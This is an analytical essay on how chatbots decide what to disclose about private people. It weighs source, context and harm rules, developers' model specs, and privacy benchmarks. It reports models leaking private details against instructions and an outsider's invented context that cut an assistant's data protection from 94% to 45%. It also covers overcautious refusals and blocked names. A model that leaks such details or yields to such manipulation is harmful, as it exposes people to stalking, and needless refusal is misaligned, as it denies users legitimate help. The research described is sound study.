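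The source rule respects the expectations of the patient forum's members, who wrote for other patients, and nobody has to predict what would happen to Ruth if her post got out. It also weakens the incentive to register under a false name, because a developer who does so gains no facts about people that its product can repeat. But the same fact can have several sources. Suppose a model learned of a minister's drunk driving conviction from a hacked police file. A strict source rule would stop it from confirming the conviction, even if every national newspaper had reported the trial. The same rule would let the model give out Ruth's address, because the crawler that copied her résumé did nothing forbidden.

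The context rule comes closest to how considerate people handle what they know. A colleague who knew about Ruth's epilepsy would tell a paramedic but not a client. The rule draws on contextual integrity. Its practical weakness is that a chatbot usually can't check who is asking, so a stalker can claim to be a paramedic.

The context rule can also allow a model to disclose stolen information when the purpose is good. Suppose thieves post a clinic's records online, a crawler collects them, and a real paramedic asks the chatbot about Ruth. The person, the asker and the purpose all fit, so the rule permits the answer, and the developer has a better product because of a theft. Nissenbaum's full theory would address this problem, since it also covers the terms on which information passes from one party to the next. A developer can repair the context rule similarly by counting a wrongful source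 as one reason against disclosure, though the paramedic's need might still outweigh it.

The harm rule leaves the most room for ordinary questions and is close to ITIF's proposal to regulate outputs instead of training data. A developer has to apply it to everyone who might ask, because the model gives much the same answer to all of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly recommends imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them.

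Suppose a share p of askers would misuse the answer, each doing harm H, and everyone else would gain a benefit B. Withholding is better when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + H). The benefit of giving out Ruth's address is small, because most people with a good reason to have it can ask her. If B is 1 and H is 500, the threshold is 1/501, so the model should withhold the address if more than about one asker in 500 would misuse it. For her office telephone number, H might be only 2. If B is still 1, the model should give out the number unless more than a third of askers would misuse it.

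These numbers are guesses, and the rule is least reliable for people in unusual circumstances. Revealing where Ruth works is harmless, but revealing the same fact about a woman who had moved to escape a violent husband could get her killed, and her work profile would give no hint of the danger. The rule also ignores wrongs that do no damage. Ruth would still have reason to feel betrayed if a neighbour found out about her epilepsy out of curiosity and did nothing with the information.

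### Ruth's four items under each rule

Suppose the man who met Ruth once asks a chatbot about her without giving a reason, and the chatbot can produce all four facts. A chatbot relying on recall alone probably couldn't.

| What he would learn | Access rule | Source rule | Context rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her job and employer, from the work profile | Tell him | Tell him | Tell him | Tell him |
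| Her epilepsy, from the forum post | Tell him, if a free account counts as access | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| That she was at the march, from her friend's photograph | Tell him | Tell him | Withhold | Unclear |
| Her home address, from the résumé | Tell him | Tell him | Withhold | Withhold |

The rules agree on the work profile because Ruth wrote it for strangers. They disagree about the forum post only if a free account counts as access, and American courts have drawn that line at the login. If the crawler had found her post pasted on an open blog, the source rule would also let the model repeat her diagnosis, but the context and harm rules still would not.

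The photograph is the hardest item. The page was open, so the access rule and the source rule both allow the model to mention it. The context rule forbids it, because Ruth's friend was showing the photograph to people they both knew, and a near-stranger isn't one of them. The harm rule gives no clear answer. Ruth marched down a public street, and most people who learned of it wouldn't care, but someone hostile to asylum seekers might want the names of everyone there. If she had given a speech from the platform, even the context rule would let the model mention it.

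The source rule does not protect Ruth's address, the most dangerous of the four facts, because it came from a careless college rather than a thief. The rule withholds only the forum post, which the context and harm rules would also withhold. It would make a difference for a trivial fact in a stolen file, such as which supermarket Ruth uses. Hardly anybody could hurt her with that, but the thief still had no right to pass it on.

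### Officials, leaks and court records

The source rule works worst when the information reveals wrongdoing. Suppose hackers publish a minister's emails showing that he steered public contracts to his brother's firm. A strict source rule would bar a model from discussing them. A crude harm rule would too, because the minister could lose his job. A usable harm rule has to ignore consequences that a person deserves. The context rule does better, since voters are the proper audience for a minister's conduct in office. If the emails also mention his treatment for depression, the same rule would have the model leave that out unless it affected his work.

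In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio station had broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call between two union officials during a school district pay dispute. The station had not made the recording but had reason to know that it was unlawful. The US Supreme Court held six to three that the state could not punish the station, because the call concerned a matter of public importance. The Court did not decide whether the same protection would cover trade secrets or domestic gossip.

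*Bartnicki* limits what the state may punish and doesn't oblige a developer to repeat anything. But it is a good argument against an absolute source rule, because the Court distinguished the person who stole the information from the person who passed it on, and considered whether the public needed it. That reasoning would not support publishing Ruth's forum post.

Suppose a published judgment and a hacked police file both record that a builder defrauded a customer. A model can repeat what the judgment contains, much as a court can admit evidence from an illegal search if the police also obtained it lawfully. If the file also gives the victim's new address, the model should not disclose it, because the address isn't in the judgment.

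Obtaining a fact legitimately doesn't settle whether a model should repeat it, either. A homeowner about to hire the builder has a good reason to know of last year's conviction, but a neighbour asking about it in 25 years will have a weaker one, even though the judgment will still be in the archive. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Google Spain* (2014), when it let people ask search engines to drop outdated links from searches for their names while the pages stayed online.

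### Many harmless facts about one person

Combining facts can identify someone who posts under a nickname. Suppose that, over several years, someone on a patient forum mentions that she is a woman, lives in a city of 200,000 people, works as a quantity surveyor and has just turned forty. If half the city's residents are women, one in 2,000 is a quantity surveyor, one in 50 is the right age, and these traits are independent, about one person fits the description (200,000 × 1/2 × 1/2,000 × 1/50 = 1). In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode area, sex and date of birth together could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 per cent.

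A language model makes this kind of joining easier because it can read the posts and suggest the connection itself. The EDPB warns that models may infer new information about a person by combining what they learned about that person with what they learned about others, and it treats the models' ability to reason as a further risk.

All four rules can fail to stop a user from building a profile if the model applies them to one question at a time. They may allow it to reveal Ruth's job, her college and the march she attended in separate answers. A developer could have its model decline to compile everything it can find about a private person. This would stop a lazy user, but a patient one can spread the questions over ten conversations, and the agents in *Profiling for Pennies* do such work cheaply. The company could detect this by tracking which people each customer asks about, but that would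 be a new form of surveillance.

The philosopher Thomas Ploug has proposed a legal right against AI profiling based on public data. As Orrù explains, the right would apply whatever the purpose of the profiling, because Ploug thinks profiling exposes people to social control and stigma, including a damaged view of themselves. It would not be absolute, and people could waive it by consenting. Orrù doubts that individuals could use it. They would have to discover that somebody was profiling them, perhaps years after they posted, and one person's consent also exposes relatives who may share a predisposition to the same illness. Her objection applies less to a refusal that the developer builds in for everybody, because that protection doesn't depend on individual complaints.

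### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published instructions for its models, OpenAI (2025) told them to decline requests for private or sensitive details about someone, including details already "available somewhere online". This directly contradicts the access rule. The instruction was root-level, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models could switch it off.

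The rule depended mainly on the type of information and the person's role in public life. A model was to give a user the telephone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. It could list estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, since they advertise for customers. If a user wanted the home addresses, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company, the model was to refuse to give any of them, even those that had leaked, and suggest a better way to approach the firm.

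OpenAI set a rule about sources only in the part about creators' rights, where it told models not to get users past a paywall. For personal information, the test was whether it was private, however it had reached the web. OpenAI made an exception for files that the user supplied. Given an alumni directory, a model was to assume that the user had the right to it and turn it into a spreadsheet of names and telephone numbers. That assumption is sensible when the user is a college secretary, but it also helps someone who has stolen the directory.

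Purpose mattered less. Under the 2025 text, whether information was private depended partly on context, but there was no exception for informational or historical uses. Its rules on illegal activity barred models from ever asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This avoids interrogating honest people, and such questions wouldn't catch liars anyway. It also means that the model must apply the context rule with very little information about the asker.

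OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the whole text. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He noticed that OpenAI's explanation of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information, and he thought this was a change for the worse because it made physical harm less prominent.

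The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on using context such as past conversations, files and search results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, the section explicitly calls for contextual integrity. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The model also "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and has to consider whether information is out of date, open to misreading or meant for a different audience.

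This is almost exactly the context rule, but it mainly protects users and what they have told the model, and Ruth may never have used the product. The example is also easy, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance for difficult cases. A harder case would be a manager who asks whether an employee's public posts suggest she is pregnant. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

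The clearest rule against aggregation was in the usage policies that OpenAI applied to customers from October 2025. They forbade attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which replaced them on 20 November, states that the company's rules are not a substitute for the law, professional duties or ethical obligations. Google's prohibited-use policy, revised in December 2024, forbids tracking or monitoring people without consent. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids users to collect or infer private information about people unless they have a legal right to do so. Meta has little way of checking whether users comply, since anyone can run Llama on their own computer.

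Anthropic gives its models fewer fixed rules. Its constitution lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, along with access to information, but does not include privacy among its few absolute prohibitions. Claude should also consider how much its help adds to what people can freely get elsewhere, so availability counts as a reason to answer, whereas OpenAI's 2025 rule required models to disregard it. The constitution has no specific rule for facts from gated or leaked sources. This approach works better in unusual cases, but Ruth would find it harder to predict what Claude might tell somebody about her.

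### How well models follow contextual norms

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models follow published guidance. ConfAIde, by Niloofar Mireshghallah, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, was one of the first benchmarks based on contextual integrity. In its simplest tasks, the model judges how sensitive a piece of information is. In the hardest, it reads the transcript of a meeting where people discuss a secret before the person it concerns arrives, then writes a summary that everyone at the meeting will read.

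PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, tests models' actions as well as their answers to questions. The researchers collected 493 privacy norms and turned each into a story, then into a simulated task in which an AI assistant reads its user's messages and files and writes an email or post. Models that correctly answered a question about whether to share something often shared it anyway when they wrote the message.

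Two benchmarks from 2025 tested newer models. MAGPIE has several AI agents work together on tasks such as negotiating, where each agent needs some of its private information to complete the task. CIMemories gives a model more than a hundred remembered details about an invented user and checks which of them appear in messages to different recipients.

| Benchmark | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, 2023 | GPT-4 and ChatGPT | Revealed private information where people would not in 39% and 57% of cases |
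| PrivacyLens, 2024 | GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B | Leaked in 26% and 39% of cases, even with instructions to protect privacy |
| MAGPIE, 2025 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Leaked up to 35% and 51% of the sensitive information, despite instructions not to |
| CIMemories, 2025 | Several leading models | Included up to 69% of the details that did not belong in the message |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show that models are getting worse. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and the current ones may well do better. The most useful result in CIMemories is that disclosures add up with repeated use. GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1 per cent of the details about a user that were inappropriate to share after one task, and 9.6 per cent after forty. Running the same prompt five times raised the share to 25.1 per cent. A model that rarely discloses such details in any one task can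 still reveal a good deal about someone whose information it uses every day, just as a thousand attempts may extract an address that ten do not.

Training can make models leak less personal information. In 2025 Guangchen Lan and colleagues had models reason about what was appropriate to share, and rewarded them for getting it right on about 700 invented examples. The models then leaked less on the PrivacyLens benchmark and still did their tasks. But outsiders can also trick models into leaking data. In 2024 Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google tested an assistant that held a user's personal details and talked to outside parties. It protected 94 per cent of the data it should have withheld, but only 45 per cent after the outsider sent one message inventing a different context for the conversation. The researchers raised this to 97 per cent by having a separate model choose the data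 relevant to the task before the assistant read anything from the outsider.

A model that decides what to disclose partly on the asker's account of himself will be vulnerable to false accounts, such as a stalker's claim to be a paramedic. Basing disclosure on the purpose of a request works when a user's assistant can fix that purpose in advance, for instance when booking a restaurant. It is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which learns the purpose only from the person asking.

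None of these benchmarks tests Ruth's situation directly, because the private information was always in the prompt or in files given to the model. The evidence about memorisation is more useful for judging whether a model will repeat something about a stranger from its training data.

### Live search and recalled facts

When a chatbot searches the web, it has the address and text of each page it reads, and often a date. Its operator can exclude people-search sites and known hosts of stolen files, respect sites' instructions to crawlers, and give the user a link. In 2025, OpenAI asked its models to cite sources for personal data where possible. A link lets the user check whether the page is about the right Ruth Keane, and lets Ruth see which page she needs to have removed.

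A page's address identifies a copy, not the original source, so the blog with Ruth's pasted forum post would still look acceptable. The source also doesn't settle the question when an assistant uses its user's own account. If a member of the patient forum asks his assistant to summarise this week's discussion, the summary does Ruth no wrong, because he is entitled to read her post. It would be wrong for the assistant to quote her in an email to her employer, even though the source is the same gated page, because the audience is different.

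When a model recalls a fact, it usually has no record of the page the fact came from, and attribution methods often can't identify that page. The practical time to apply a source rule is therefore before training, when every page still has its address and the dataset maker can drop health forums or pages from a known leak. The EDPB also recommends timestamping scraped data, which would help a developer remove old résumés. After training, the developer has to base any limits on the type of information.

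Another flaw of a source rule at the answering stage is that refusing can reveal the fact. Suppose the model declines to discuss a person's health only when it has information from a gated page. The man asks whether Ruth has asthma, and it replies that it has no information. He asks about epilepsy, and it replies that it can't discuss that, so he can infer that she has it. To avoid this, the model has to treat all questions about a private person's health alike, whether or not it has any information about her.

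### Removal requests and blocked names

People can ask AI companies to remove information about them. In a notice on model training, Anthropic acknowledges that it may incidentally process the data of people who have never used its services, and describes the rights they may have. A request form that OpenAI introduced in 2023 asked for the prompts that had produced the information. This works for someone who has already seen the answer, but Ruth would have to question the chatbot about herself, perhaps many times, to find out whether she had anything to report.

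How a company carries out a successful request matters as much. In 2024 noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block all answers about him but not the wrong date alone.

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through the sentence and displayed an error. People suspected a link to the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild, or to David Mayer, a British-based theatre historian whose name had ended up on a security watchlist because a wanted militant had used it as an alias. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write it again.

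Several other names had the same effect, some for reasons that were easier to guess. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery case where he had been the whistleblower. The chatbot had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against the American law professor Jonathan Turley. Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had asked OpenAI to erase his data.

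Blocking a name was a crude way to protect these men from false statements, though it did protect them. Other people named Brian Hood could not use ChatGPT for anything containing their name, such as a cover letter. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside also showed that an image with "David Mayer" in barely visible lettering could make ChatGPT break off its response, so a website could have used the trick to stop the chatbot from reading its pages. An error message that appears only for certain people can also make users wonder what those people are hiding.

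A better filter would look for a name together with the particular fact, such as Ruth's name with her street, and let everything else through. It would have to recognise paraphrases, and it would need a list of the facts people most want hidden, which the company would have to guard carefully. *Google Spain* is a fair guide for deciding requests, since it requires a search engine to consider the person's role in public life before dropping a link. A minister who wants his contracts forgotten should get a different reply from the one Ruth gets. KIberblick reports that under the new Model Spec, a model must not claim to have deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know that it has, so a chatbot should not assure Ruth that her address is gone.

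### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every question about a named person would protect privacy well but be useless for much legitimate work. A reporter tracing who owns a row of dangerous flats has to match names and home addresses across company filings. A historian may need the medical history of a dead president. OpenAI's 2025 privacy rule was set at root level, so a newspaper that built a research tool on OpenAI's models could not turn it off.

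Limiting what a model says about people can also obstruct safety checks. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord has kept deposits unlawfully, and a woman may want to know whether the man she has started seeing has a record of violence. Both are asking for unflattering facts about a private person, and on the surface their questions look much like a stalker's. OpenAI evidently saw the danger of refusing too much, because its examples in the 2025 text treat withholding a mayor's office number or a list of estate agents on privacy grounds as an error. Researchers can measure such errors by counting wrongful refusals alongside leaks. In CIMemories, the models that leaked the least information often omitted details that the task required.

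Commercial pressure probably favors answering, though. A customer who gets an unhelpful refusal can complain or switch to a competitor. Ruth won't complain that a chatbot gave a stranger her address, because nobody will tell her.

A model can often help without stating a fact about someone, by sending the asker to whoever holds it. For example, medical regulators publish registers of doctors, and police in England and Wales have run a scheme since 2014, known as Clare's Law, that lets people ask whether a partner has a history of violence. Officers check who is asking and why before they disclose anything, which a chatbot cannot do. Referral doesn't help a reporter with ten thousand company filings. For work like that, a developer would do better to offer verified newsrooms a separate service, with its own rules on what they may collect and keep.
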